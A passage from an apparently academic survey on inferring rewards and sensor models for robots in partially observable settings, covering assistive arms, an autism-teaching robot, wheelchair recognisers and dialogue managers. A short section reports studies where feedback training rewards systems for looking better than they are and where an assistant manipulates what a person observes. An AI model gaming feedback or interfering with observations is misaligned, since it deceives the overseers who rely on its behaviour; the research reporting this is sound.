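People may also change type. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes robots that infer how willing a person is to adapt. In one example, a user steers an assistive arm towards one bottle, but the robot rates another higher. The arm first moves straight ahead, between the two. If the user follows with the joystick, the robot leads them to the bottle it rates higher. If the user keeps steering towards their own choice, the robot goes there instead. Teams performed better this way than when the robot always followed the user, and people trusted the robot about as much. But the robot was maximising its own reward function rather than learning to do what the person wanted. *A Unified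 Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) adds a hidden variable for how a person's responses change over repeated encounters, for example when a driver learns to avoid an autonomous car that keeps merging in front of them.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adds neural networks to the clustering approach. Its agent, TALENTS, plays a cooperative cooking game. A network compresses recorded games between artificial players into short vectors, a clustering algorithm groups these into strategies, and the agent learns how to play with each group. During a game, the agent multiplies each strategy's weight by a factor based on how well it predicted the partner's last action, then shares a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all strategies. With a learning rate of 1, this is the MOMDP belief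 update for a partner who, with probability $\alpha$ at each step, picks a new strategy at random.

The sharing makes a change of strategy much easier to notice. Suppose there are two strategies, and each action is twice as probable under the partner's current strategy as under the other. Without sharing, if the partner switches after 50 actions, the belief takes another 50 to return to even odds. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the new strategy is the more probable one after four actions. In simulation, a version without sharing failed to adapt when the researchers replaced the partner halfway through.

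In an online study, 119 people played with TALENTS and two other agents, and their teams scored significantly higher with TALENTS than with either of the others. Because TALENTS had learned only from artificial players, this result suggests that types can transfer to people who provided no data. When a partner uses a new strategy, TALENTS still responds as it would to the closest known one. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* cites a mathematical bound on the resulting loss, but the bound concerns how well the agent predicts actions, and two partners who act almost alike could still need very different help.

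### Teaching by command, prompt and praise

Hussein, Begum and Petrik apply reward learning in a fully observable model to a robot that teaches children with autism. They chose two exercises from applied behaviour analysis, a rigidly structured teaching method. In the greeting exercise, the robot waves and says hello. If the child responds correctly, the robot praises them and says goodbye. Otherwise it prompts the child once ("Please say hello") and checks again. The object-naming exercise works the same way with the question "what is this", but allows several prompts.

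The POMDP has two hidden states, compliant and non-compliant, and four actions: command, prompt, praise and end the session. The researchers estimated the transition and observation models from how often each event occurred in the demonstrations. To collect these demonstrations, they operated a robot remotely while six college students without autism played the child in at least 18 interactions each. This produced 189 videos of greetings and 165 of object naming. Neural networks trained to detect the cues in a greeting were right 98.4% of the time for sound and 92.6% for gaze and gestures.

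Hussein and colleagues first wrote the rewards by hand. With a reward of 1 for the correct final action and 0 for everything else, the robot never prompted and matched the demonstrator 75% of the time. Large penalties for mistakes, such as −60 for praising a non-compliant child, raised the match rate to 91%. They then tried two ways of turning the POMDP into a fully observable problem, where they learned the rewards with Ng and Russell's algorithm.

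#### Observations as states

The simpler reduction treats what the robot observes as the state. The greeting exercise has three cues (gaze, speech and a hand gesture), which give eight combinations. Six count as compliant, and two (gaze alone and no cue at all) count as non-compliant. The reduction assumes that the robot detects every cue correctly.

This suits the demonstrations, because the operator presumably knew whether the child had responded. But the reduced model leaves out missed responses, so a prompt is useful only for changing what the child does. A real robot may also need to prompt again because it didn't hear the answer. The learned rewards go back into the original POMDP, where the planner can account for missed responses. However, the demonstrations can't show how certain the operator would want the robot to be before it praises a child.

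#### Dividing the belief into segments

The other reduction keeps some of the uncertainty. It divides the belief that the child is compliant into segments, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and makes each segment a state. After each observation, the method updates the belief with Bayes' rule and rounds it to the nearest segment.

Rounding can erase weak evidence. Suppose the belief is 0.5 and the robot detects a cue that is 1.5 times as likely from a compliant child. The belief should rise to 0.6, but the method rounds it back to 0.5. Four such cues in a row should raise it to 0.84, but in the reduced model it stays at 0.5. Rounding also turns any belief above 0.875 into 1, where the reduced process ends, so the method leaves out robots that still prompt at a belief of 0.9.

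The method then has to convert rewards for belief segments into rewards for the two original states. The printed formula appears to intend

$$R(s,a) = \sum_b r(b,a)\, b(s)$$

so that each segment contributes according to its probability for the state. This distorts the balance between actions. Suppose the correct rewards are 10 for praising a compliant child, −10 for praising a non-compliant one, and −1 for a prompt in either state. The rewards for praise at the five segments are then −10, −5, 0, 5 and 10. The formula converts them to 12.5 and −12.5, and converts the prompt to −2.5. A mistake that was ten times as bad as a prompt is now only five times as bad, so the robot would take more risks. Fitting a straight line through the five rewards would avoid this.

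Both reductions also inherit a limitation of the two-state POMDP, which doesn't record how many prompts the robot has given. The robot can stop after the right number only if the failed prompts lower its belief enough to make ending the session the best action.

### How the teaching robot scored

Four new participants did both exercises with the robot acting on its own. Hussein and colleagues measured how often it chose the correct action with each set of rewards, including those from two of Choi and Kim's algorithms:

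| Source of the rewards | Greeting | Object naming |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and Kim, dynamic programming | 87.5% | 80% |
| Choi and Kim, witness | 89.6% | 65% |
| Written by hand | 91.6% | 85% |
| Belief segments | 93.75% | 85% |
| Observations as states | 100% | 90% |

With the rewards from Choi and Kim's algorithms, the robot praised a child only when it was at least 99% sure of a correct response, and it often prompted people who had already answered. When it learned rewards by treating observations as states, it gave praise at about 80%. If a detector is right 92.6% of the time for either state, one positive reading raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.926. That is enough for the 80% threshold, but the other two thresholds, 99.2% and 99.8%, require two and three readings respectively. The margin rule may explain the higher thresholds, since in the two-direction chair it also made asking more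 attractive than the true rewards did.

The differences in the table are small. The percentages are consistent with 48 scored actions for greetings and 20 for object naming. If those totals are right, belief segments beat the handwritten rewards by one action in greetings and tied in object naming, while observations as states beat them by four actions in greetings and one in object naming. With only four participants, this is weak evidence that the reductions are better in general, but it does show that they can work on a small, tightly structured task. A programmer could also write the steps of such a task directly as rules ("if there is a response, praise it"), but the experiment didn't compare the reductions with that approach.

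### Corrections and changing partners

The robot co-worker assumes it can see everything except the person's type, and it updates its belief about the type without rounding. The teaching robot is uncertain whether the child has responded, but it learned its rewards in a model that removed or rounded that uncertainty. The first approach fails when the list of types is incomplete, and the second fails when it matters whether the child has "probably" or "almost certainly" responded.

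Neither robot improves its observation model from the user's corrections. Nikolaidis and colleagues set the model by hand and left learning it to future work, while Hussein and colleagues estimated its probabilities by counting events in the demonstrations and then kept them fixed. If a worker says "no, the other side", or a teacher points out that the child did answer, neither robot learns that it misread the person. Doshi and Roy's wheelchair, by contrast, could learn new words from the answers to its policy queries. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) also has the robot ask questions, in household and workplace tasks. The robot has a belief about the user's preferences and can ask about them, ask to be taught a skill, or ask the person to do the task.

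Recorded demonstrations are also limited because they show how a person behaves with one particular partner. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the robot learn the other party's rewards while interacting with them. The algorithm alternates between fitting a reward function to the other party's recent behaviour and adjusting the robot's policy, which changes the behaviour the robot observes next. The two parties can have different goals, like a car and a pedestrian at a crossing.

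In a simulated navigation task with a human, a robot that learned during the interaction got a total reward of −21.1, close to the −20.2 of a method that knew both reward functions. A method that assumed the two shared one reward function got −54.2, and one that learned from demonstrations with the robot's initial behaviour got −101.5. The last method also seems to have kept the robot's initial, untrained reward function, so comparing against it probably overstates the benefit of learning during the interaction. The algorithm could fully observe the simulated human's state and actions, so it never had to distinguish an unusual preference from a sensor error.

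## What an expert's actions reveal about sensors, and what they leave ambiguous

The robots in the previous section learned rewards from demonstrations but kept their observation models fixed. An expert's decisions also contain evidence about the sensors. If an operator hears "left" and asks again before turning the wheelchair, the operator probably doesn't trust a single answer. Makino and Takeuchi (2012) use this idea to estimate model parameters in *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments*. They assume the expert knows the true POMDP and look for the parameters, in any part of the model, that would make the expert's choices sensible.

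### Two kinds of evidence in one log

A demonstration $D$ consists of actions $a_1, \dots, a_L$ and the observations $z_1, \dots, z_L$ that followed them. If $\theta$ stands for the unknown parameters and $b_i$ for the belief just before action $i$, the probability of the demonstration is a product of two factors:

$$p(D \mid \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} \pi_\theta(b_i, a_i)\; \times\; \prod_{i=1}^{L} \Pr(z_i \mid b_i, a_i, \theta)$$

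The second factor measures how well the parameters predict what the recogniser returned. Expectation-maximization uses only this factor, so it would learn just as much from a log of random actions. The first factor is the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have made the recorded choices. Makino and Takeuchi allow for occasional mistakes with a soft-max policy:

$$\pi_\theta(b,a) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(b,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_\theta(b,a'))}$$

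Here $Q_\theta(b,a)$ is the same expected return as in the Bayes risk, calculated with the parameters $\theta$. A larger $\beta$ means the expert picks the best action more consistently.

Suppose the expert in the two-direction chair hears "left", asks again, hears "left" again and turns left. The rewards are known, and the recogniser is either 85% or 98% accurate. To keep the arithmetic short, let $Q$ be only the expected immediate reward, with $\beta = 0.3$.

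| Probability of | 85% accurate | 98% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again after one "left" | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Turning left after two | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| The second answer matching the first | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| All three | 0.57 | 0.06 |

The matching answers slightly favour the better recogniser. But an expert with that recogniser would hardly ever have asked again, so overall the demonstration is about nine times as probable with 85% accuracy as with the better recogniser.

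The expert's choices also distinguish a recogniser with 85% accuracy from one with 15%, which repeated answers alone cannot do. An expert with the 15% recogniser would turn right after hearing "left" twice.

Like the oracles in earlier sections, the expert must have heard only what the log contains.

### Searching for the parameters

When only the rewards are unknown, the expert's beliefs are the same under every candidate reward function. But changing the recogniser's accuracy changes every belief in the log as well as the best policy, so it is hard to calculate which way to adjust the parameters. Makino and Takeuchi offer two ways to deal with this.

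The first algorithm searches for the most probable set of parameters. A gradient-free optimizer proposes a candidate set, and the point-based solver SARSOP finds the optimal policy for it. The algorithm then replays the log to compute both factors, multiplies them by the prior and tries another candidate nearby. Because the search is local, it may miss the most probable set.

The second draws samples from the whole posterior:

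1. Draw a sequence of hidden states that fits the log and the current parameters.
2. Draw a new value for one parameter, using counts from that sequence as if the states had been visible.
3. Solve the resulting POMDP and compute the probability $p'$ of the expert's choices.
4. Accept the new value with probability $\min(1, p'/p)$, where $p$ is the same probability under the old value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other parameters, then return to step 1.

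Steps 3 and 4 distinguish this sampler from an ordinary one that learns from observations alone, and they require it to solve a POMDP for every proposed value.

The posterior no longer has the form of Dirichlet counts, so a Bayes-adaptive planner can't use it directly. Makino and Takeuchi add a hidden variable to the state that identifies which of the sampled models is correct. The robot starts by giving each model equal probability and updates these probabilities as it acts. With 90 samples, the two-state tiger problem becomes an ordinary POMDP with 180 states.

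### What the tests recovered

In the tiger problem, the learner didn't know how often the tiger was on the left, how accurate listening was on each side, or the penalty for meeting the tiger. Its prior for hearing was worth five correct answers and three errors. Its prior for the penalty was centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 50. Each of 100 simulated demonstrations lasted 100 steps, enough to open a door about 22 times. The table compares the root-mean-square errors of expectation-maximization and the search for the most probable parameters:

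| Unknown | True value | Observations only | Observations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tiger is on the left | 0.60 | 0.091 | 0.059 |
| Accuracy when it is on the left | 0.85 | 0.145 | 0.048 |
| Accuracy when it is on the right | 0.85 | 0.170 | 0.061 |
| Penalty for meeting the tiger | 100 | – | 22.3 |

Using the expert's choices cut the error in the estimated hearing accuracy to about a third. The resulting policies were not much worse than the expert's, whereas learning from observations alone occasionally produced very bad ones. Some of this difference may come from the penalty, because observations give no evidence about it and the prior set it to half its true value.

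On average, the estimates still put the accuracy at about 81% and the penalty at about 82. Both are too low and lean towards the prior, as one would expect from short demonstrations. An expert with worse hearing needs to listen more, but one with a smaller penalty needs to listen less, so the two errors offset each other and are harder to detect from the expert's actions.

The second test was a simulated ticket machine that must identify a traveller's origin and destination through an unreliable recogniser. It had 192 hidden states and 15 unknown parameters, of which four described which routes people prefer, nine how they talk and two how often the recogniser errs. From each of 12 demonstrations of 300 steps, the learner that used the expert's choices produced a significantly better policy than the one that used observations alone. Its policy was still worse than the expert's, which Makino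 and Takeuchi suspect was due to the solver having only 40 seconds for each candidate. None of the 15 unknowns was a reward, so only the tiger problem tested whether rewards and sensors can be learned together. In both tests the expert was a POMDP solved with the true parameters.

### Two models with the same behaviour

Suppose an expert looks only one step ahead and turns the chair as soon as the expected reward is greater than −1, the reward for a question. A correct turn earns 10 and a wrong one carries a penalty of $P$. The expert therefore turns when the belief in the likelier direction satisfies

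$$10\,b - P(1-b) > -1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad b > \frac{P-1}{P+10}$$

Two quite different models then lead to the same decisions:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's accuracy | 85% | 95% |
| Penalty for a wrong turn | 100 | 300 |
| Belief needed to turn | 0.90 | 0.965 |
| Belief after one net matching answer | 0.85: ask | 0.95: ask |
| Belief after two | 0.97: turn | 0.997: turn |

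Model A describes a mediocre recogniser and a fairly relaxed user, and Model B describes a good recogniser and a user who hates mistakes. Given the same answers, both experts always act the same way, so the first factor in the likelihood is the same for both models, however long the log. Planning further ahead doesn't help tell them apart, since waiting for a lead of two is also the best long-run policy under both models with a discount factor of 0.95. Policy queries, which Doshi-Velez and colleagues used to learn all parts of a model at once, wouldn't help either, because an oracle would respond the same way under both models.

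Many other pairs of accuracy and penalty produce this behaviour. With 75% accuracy, the penalty can be anywhere between 34 and 100. With 85%, the range is 63 to 354, and with 95% it is 210 to about 3,970.

An expert who makes occasional mistakes reveals a little more. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, the expert would turn too early, after a single answer, 16% of the time in Model A and 21% of the time in Model B. Detecting this difference would take hundreds of decisions, and the learner would need to know $\beta$. Otherwise, it couldn't use decisions made after one or two answers to rule out a third model with 90% accuracy, a penalty of 164 and a $\beta$ of about 0.26, which gives the same probabilities as Model A at both points. In the tiger test, Makino and Takeuchi's learner knew $\beta$, the reward for listening and the prize, which made the penalty much easier to determine.

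### What would separate them

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the recogniser. If people read 100 commands from a script, Model A predicts about 15 errors and Model B about 5. Even unlabelled recordings help if users repeat themselves, since two answers about the same wish match 74.5% of the time in Model A and 90.5% in Model B. This evidence comes through the second factor of the likelihood, which is a good reason to keep the recogniser's outputs as well as the expert's actions.

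Knowing the reward also narrows the range of possible accuracies for the expert's recogniser. If the penalty is 100, an expert who waits for a lead of two must have a recogniser between 75% and 90% accurate. That rules out Model B but still leaves a wide range.

The other option is to watch the expert in a different situation. Suppose the chair is next to a staircase, where a wrong turn is five times as bad. In Model A, the expert needs a belief of 0.978 and asks a third question. In Model B, the threshold rises to 0.993, but two matching answers are still enough. Or suppose the expert uses a headset that everyone knows is 80% accurate. Two matching answers then give a belief of 0.94, so the expert turns in Model A and asks again in Model B. The change has to be large enough to alter the expert's decision in at least one model. If wrong turns near the staircase were only twice as bad, the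 expert would act as before in both.

### Preferences and beliefs

Economists have a similar problem when they infer what people want from the choices they make. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields' work on this problem. They assume a person maximises expected discounted reward and chooses with soft-max probabilities. They explain that, without further restrictions, even perfect knowledge of the choice probabilities does not determine the person's rewards, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. The probabilities reveal only the differences between the $Q$ values of the available actions.

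Rawat and Rust's survey mainly concerns problems in which the decision maker sees the state, but it applies to the chair if we treat the expert's belief as the state. The recogniser's assumed accuracy then determines how one belief leads to the next. With five possible beliefs and three actions, the survey's formulas give 10 free numbers for the behaviour and 86 for the model meant to explain it.

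They also give a trivial solution that always fits, which is to set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability. If the expert asks 84% of the time after one "left" and turns left 16% of the time, the rewards are −0.18 for asking and −1.83 for turning. A planner with these rewards reproduces the expert perfectly. But the planner would be useless with a new microphone, because its rewards describe what the expert did with the old one, not what the user wants.

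Each way out that Rawat and Rust describe adds an assumption:

- If the reward is known, behaviour can reveal beliefs. They cite a study of professional tennis players that assumed a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, it could estimate how the players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances.
- Under "rational expectations", the person's beliefs match the true probabilities, so an analyst can estimate them from data.
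- If beliefs and the discount factor are known, it is enough to know the reward for one action in every state. A wrong value for this reward can still fit the behaviour perfectly and then give wrong predictions when conditions change.
- Watching the same person in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the rewards up to a constant, again with known beliefs.

Calibrating the wheelchair's recogniser helps to choose between the models only under rational expectations, where the expert knows the recogniser's true accuracy. A measured accuracy of 95% supports Model B if the expert knew that figure, but an expert who wrongly believed it was 85% would behave the same way with a penalty of 100. Makino and Takeuchi's method can't represent such an expert because it uses one number for both the real accuracy and the accuracy the expert assumes.

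Research on animal and human behaviour has separated an agent's rewards from its perception or its assumptions about the world. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) models animals as acting optimally under possibly incorrect assumptions, and infers both the assumptions and the rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends this to continuous movements and recovers both for a simulated agent. *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems disentangles perceptual uncertainty* (2023) uses an explicit model of sensory and motor noise, and reports separating perception from costs in two standard control problems and two human tasks. These results are consistent with the wheelchair example, because a continuous movement probably reveals much more than a choice between asking and turning, and the form of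 the noise model rules out many alternative explanations.

What an analyst learns first can also matter. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, when information is costly to acquire, an analyst who knows people's utilities and information costs can infer their prior beliefs from their decisions, even if those beliefs are wrong. When several models still fit the behavior, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) suggests comparing what they all predict in a new situation. Models A and B make the same predictions in the open room, so a robot could safely use either there. Their predictions differ near the staircase, so the robot should find out more before relying on either.

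### Information missing from the record

Sometimes an expert seems to choose badly because the log leaves out something the expert saw. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records don't include blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong 25% of the time.

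Benac and colleagues assume the opposite, that the experts are close to optimal, and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make their choices look close to optimal. They first learn one reward function from the recorded data. They then freeze it and learn separate adjustments to the reward for each episode, penalizing their total size. If the shared reward already explains an expert's choices, the adjustments stay near zero.

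In a simulated navigation task, an expert went left or right at one point depending on a hidden signal. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning correctly predicted 67.9% of the actions around that point, while the new method predicted 99.6%. The new method's higher accuracy is expected because its adjustments are fitted to the same actions they explain. The size of the adjustments is more informative, at 1.2 with one hidden signal, 1.1 when the same signal governed two decisions, and 2.7 when two independent signals did.

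The method also gave sensible results on real intensive-care records. The size was 13.7 when the learner had only the elapsed time, 13.6 when it also had measurements that predict little about treatment, and 5.6 when it had all the recorded data. Doctors presumably also use unrecorded information, such as how a patient looks.

For the wheelchair, this could flag a caregiver who turned at once after a garbled transcript because they had heard the user directly. But the method can't tell missing information from a difference in preferences, because two doctors who saw the same things but valued them differently would also need separate adjustments to the reward.

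### Inferring rewards without a sensor model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) describes a way to infer costs without estimating the observation model. It applies to stopping problems, where someone gathers evidence and then makes one final choice, like an expert who asks questions and then turns the chair. The analyst doesn't know what the expert observed, how reliable the observations were or when the expert stopped.

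The analyst needs to know the true state and the expert's final choice in every trial, over an unlimited number of trials. The expert must also work in at least two environments that differ only in the costs of the final choices. Krishnamurthy's central theorem is that the behaviour is consistent with optimal stopping if and only if a set of linear inequalities has a solution. One group of inequalities requires that no other final choice would have been better given the evidence. The other requires that the expert couldn't have done better in any environment by gathering evidence the way they did in another.

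Suppose an expert turns the correct way in 97% of trials in an open room and 99.5% near a staircase, and that in each place a wrong left turn is as bad as a wrong right turn. The extra questions the expert asks near the staircase prevent 2.5 mistakes per hundred turns. They must have been worth asking there, so their average penalty per turn is at most 2.5% of the penalty for a mistake near the staircase. The expert didn't ask them in the open room, so their average penalty is also at least 2.5% of the penalty for a mistake there. These bounds hold whether the recogniser is 85% or 95% accurate.

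The result is a set of possible costs that all explain the data equally well. This set always includes the useless solution in which every cost is zero, so Krishnamurthy requires the inequalities to hold by some margin. Without that margin, the test becomes too easy to pass when the costs of mistakes and the costs of gathering evidence are both unknown.

The hardest requirement to meet for a wheelchair is knowing the true state, which ordinary logs don't contain. Trials with assigned tasks, such as those from the Wheelchair Skills Test, would supply it. But this would take many trials, and participants may care less about an assigned task than about something they want to do themselves.

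### When the person giving feedback sees only part of the situation

A person's ratings depend on what they think happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Some gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that standard training on such feedback can reward a system for looking better than it is, or for wasting effort on making a good impression.

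Knowing what a person believed helps the learner infer what they value, but it isn't always enough. Suppose a wheelchair user can't see whether the chair has scraped a wall while reversing, and after a quiet manoeuvre thinks there is a 10% chance that it did. If the user gives a score of 8, they might value a clean manoeuvre at 10 and a scrape at −10, or they might value them at 9 and −1. A second score can distinguish these cases. If a faint noise raises the user's suspicion to 60%, the first set of values gives a score of −2 and the second gives 3. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs across all observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. The learner has to know those beliefs, which Lang and Forré consider unrealistic, so they also study when a less exact model of them is enough.

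*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that acts alongside a person. The two share a reward function that only the person knows, and each may see things the other doesn't. In one example, the person chooses between two computers that differ only in the brand of processor, while the assistant needs to know whether the person prefers machines built for graphics processing. If the person simply picks the better option, the assistant learns nothing about that preference from the choice. The assistant's best strategy can then be to make one computer look like a graphics machine and see which one the person picks.

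Emmons and colleagues prove that the assistant does not need such tricks if it and the human can tell each other what they know. Their proof assumes that communication carries no penalty and that each side understands the other. Neither assumption held for Doshi's users, who had to choose from a long list of actions without knowing what had caused the wheelchair's uncertainty.

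## Learning from a small, fixed set of data

Calibrating the recogniser, watching the expert in a new situation and asking another question all require more data. Often no more can be collected because the trial has ended, and the learner must estimate hundreds of unknown parameters from a few hundred utterances. It can still go through those utterances again, use each one to estimate several parameters, or draw on knowledge from other sources.

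### Going through the data again

Many algorithms need several passes over the data because their first estimates are poor. In the earlier example, where the chair heard each of ten wishes twice, expectation-maximization (EM) needed several passes over the same 20 hearings to get from an initial guess of 0.7 to its final estimate of 0.887.

Whether repeated passes over the same data do any harm depends on what the algorithm carries over between passes. EM carries over only its parameter estimates. The version used by Locatelli and colleagues recomputes the expected counts on every pass, so they don't accumulate. Atrash and Pineau's reward learner instead kept adding to the same counts each time it went through its 263 phrases.

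Suppose a recogniser gets eight of ten labelled commands right, and its accuracy has a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior. Counting each command once gives Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Counting the same ten commands ten times gives Beta(81, 21). The mean rises only to 0.79, but the standard deviation falls to 0.04, as if the learner had heard a hundred separate commands.

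The difference hardly affects a robot that plans with the mean, but it matters much more if the robot uses its uncertainty to decide whether to ask for help. Suppose the chair consults an oracle unless it is at least 95% sure that its recogniser is right more than 70% of the time. After one pass over the data it is 69% sure, so it asks. After ten passes over the same data it is more than 98% sure, so it stops asking. A robot that samples 20 models and asks when they disagree also stops asking, because samples from a very narrow distribution nearly always agree.

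If the commands have labels and the algorithm makes ten passes, each command should add 0.1 to the counts on each pass, so that it counts once in total. If the states are hidden, the learner can start each pass from the original prior and use the previous pass only to guess the states.

More passes over the data don't guarantee the right model either, because EM can converge on a wrong one that further passes won't change. In experiments by Shaw and colleagues, EM consistently settled on models that predicted future observations correctly but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities.

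### Tying parameters

Parameter tying does reduce the error, because each estimate draws on more data. Suppose a log has 50 utterances spread evenly over 25 commands, and the recogniser is right 80% of the time on all of them. The standard error of an accuracy estimated from $n$ utterances is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

With two utterances per command, each separate estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 and has a standard error of 0.28. On average, one of the 25 commands will get an estimate of 0, which would mean that the recogniser never identifies that command correctly. A single shared estimate uses all 50 utterances and has a standard error of 0.057.

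Tying introduces a bias that more data can't remove. Suppose the recogniser is 90% accurate on 20 of the commands and 40% accurate on the other five. The average is still 80%, so the shared estimate doesn't change, but it is 40 percentage points too high for the five difficult commands. The chair will therefore act too soon on those commands.

Even so, tying can be better when data are very scarce. In this example, the typical (root-mean-square) error over the 25 commands is 0.21 with one shared estimate and 0.24 with separate ones. Separate estimates become slightly better at three utterances per command. At ten, their error is 0.11, while the error of the shared estimate is still 0.20.

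A designer who knows which commands are hard can tie them in groups, as Png and colleagues did in their simulated dialogues. Another option is to use the shared estimate as a prior for each command. If that prior is worth four utterances, a command that the recogniser gets right in four of ten utterances has an estimated accuracy of 0.51, between its own 0.40 and the shared 0.80. The shared estimate matters less as more data arrive for that command.

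### Writing the structure as rules

Lison (2014), in *Structured Probabilistic Modelling for Dialogue Management*, extends tying with probabilistic rules. A designer writes conditions in an "if … then … else" form, and the learner estimates the numbers attached to them. For a robot that learns movements from spoken instructions, one rule sets the value of asking "Was that correct?" after the robot has demonstrated a movement. The rule has one number for when the user has been silent for one to two seconds, one for two to three seconds, and one for longer. The same three numbers apply to all 28 of the robot's movements, whereas a table with separate entries for each movement would need 84.

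The data come from Wizard-of-Oz sessions, in which a hidden person acts as the robot's dialogue manager. Seven people taught movements to a Nao, a small humanoid robot, in 20 sessions lasting about an hour in total. Lison was the wizard and saw only the recogniser's list of possible transcripts with their probabilities, which avoids the problem of an oracle who knows more than the robot.

The learner goes through the wizard's decisions once, updating a distribution over the unknown values with Bayes' rule. It assumes that the wizard picks the most valuable action with probability $p$, the second most valuable with probability $(1-p)p$, and so on down the ranking. With three actions and a $p$ of 0.7, the probabilities after rescaling are 0.72, 0.22 and 0.06. Only the order of the actions matters, so the second-best action has the same probability whether it is nearly as good as the best or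 far worse. Makino and Takeuchi's soft-max rule instead depends on how much better one action is than another.

Lison compared the rules with two models that had the same inputs and less built-in structure. One was a table with an entry for each combination of situation and action. The other was a linear model, which gives each feature of the situation its own weight for each action and adds the weights up. All three learned from 765 decisions and then had to predict another 255:

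| Model | Unknown values | Decisions per unknown | Agreement with the wizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 8,962 | 0.09 | 67.4% |
| Linear | 581 | 1.3 | 61.9% |
| Rules | 24 | 32 | 82.8% |

The rules reached high agreement with only a small part of the data. The linear model learned faster than the table at first, but then levelled off and ended up below it, probably because its shared structure wrongly treats the value of an action as a simple sum. For example, asking for confirmation is useful if the robot has just moved and the user has gone quiet, but neither fact alone is a reason to ask. The table was still improving when the data ran out, and Lison expects it would eventually have caught up with the rules.

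Besides the 24 unknowns to be estimated, the rules have conditions that somebody must write. Lison wrote the rules by hand after years of work on dialogue systems, and was also the wizard the rules had to imitate. Another designer's rules might have suited this wizard less well.

#### From recordings to a simulated user

An earlier paper, Lison (2013), *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management*, used eight Wizard-of-Oz recordings, about 50 minutes in all, to build a simulated user instead of training the dialogue manager on them directly. The dialogue manager learned how users' intentions and replies depend on the robot's actions by talking to the simulated user, while the designer supplied the rewards.

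One of the rules covers the case in which the robot asks the user to confirm something they don't want. The user then says no with an unknown probability, which is the same for all 110 misunderstandings possible with 11 intentions. The complete set of rules had 14 unknown distributions, compared with 228 for a model without rules. Across 100 simulations, the model with rules learned much faster, and most of its parameters settled after a handful of dialogues.

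Lison made the simulated user from probability rules too, so it had the learner's assumptions built in, as in the wheelchair simulation by Png and colleagues. Lison accepts in the thesis that this is a valid objection and answers it with a test on people.

#### Three dialogue managers and 37 people

For that test, users told the Nao to find an object, pick it up and bring it back. Lison trained two dialogue managers, one with rules and one without, on 770 decisions from nine Wizard-of-Oz sessions. Both had to learn how users behave and how valuable each action is. A third dialogue manager was a handwritten flowchart. The 37 participants each used all three, in varying order.

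| Dialogue manager | Unknown parameters | Agreement with the wizard | Robot's turns per dialogue | Mean duration (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | none | 43.7% | 57.3 | 6:18 |
| Statistical, without rules | 433 | 54.9% | 54.6 | 7:13 |
| Statistical, with rules | 28 | 71.8% | 35.1 | 5:24 |

The agreement figures are rough because they come from a single session of 71 decisions. The results with users are stronger evidence. Dialogues were significantly shorter with the rules than with either alternative, and participants noticed that the robot less often asked them to repeat or confirm.

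The statistical model without rules did worse than the flowchart in some respects. Users had to repeat an instruction about eight times per dialogue, compared with fewer than four times for the flowchart and three for the model with rules. It handled common situations well but could get stuck on instructions that were rare in the recordings. The model with rules learned from the same recordings, but it could apply what it learned about one instruction to another.

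### An expert's knowledge as extra counts

Rules like Lison's determine the form of the model. Locatelli and colleagues instead keep the form unchanged and convert the expert's rules into pseudo-counts, which EM adds to the counts from the data. Their study is in medicine and involves no robots, but its data sets are as small as any in human-robot interaction.

The expert's rules are fuzzy, which means that a condition can be partly true. For example, a rule might state that if antibody levels are high, symptoms are high. A patient whose level is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 might satisfy "high" to a degree of 0.6. The algorithm can't apply such a rule to hidden states directly, so it works out two things from its current model: how well the rule's condition fits the observations expected in state $s$, and how well its prediction fits those expected in the next state $s'$. It multiplies the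 two and adds the results over all the rules to get the pseudo-count $N^{\text{fuzzy}}$. The transition count becomes

$$\tilde N(s,a,s') = \hat N(s,a,s') + \lambda\, N^{\text{fuzzy}}(s,a,s')$$

where $\hat N$ is EM's own count and $\lambda$ sets how much the expert's rules weigh.

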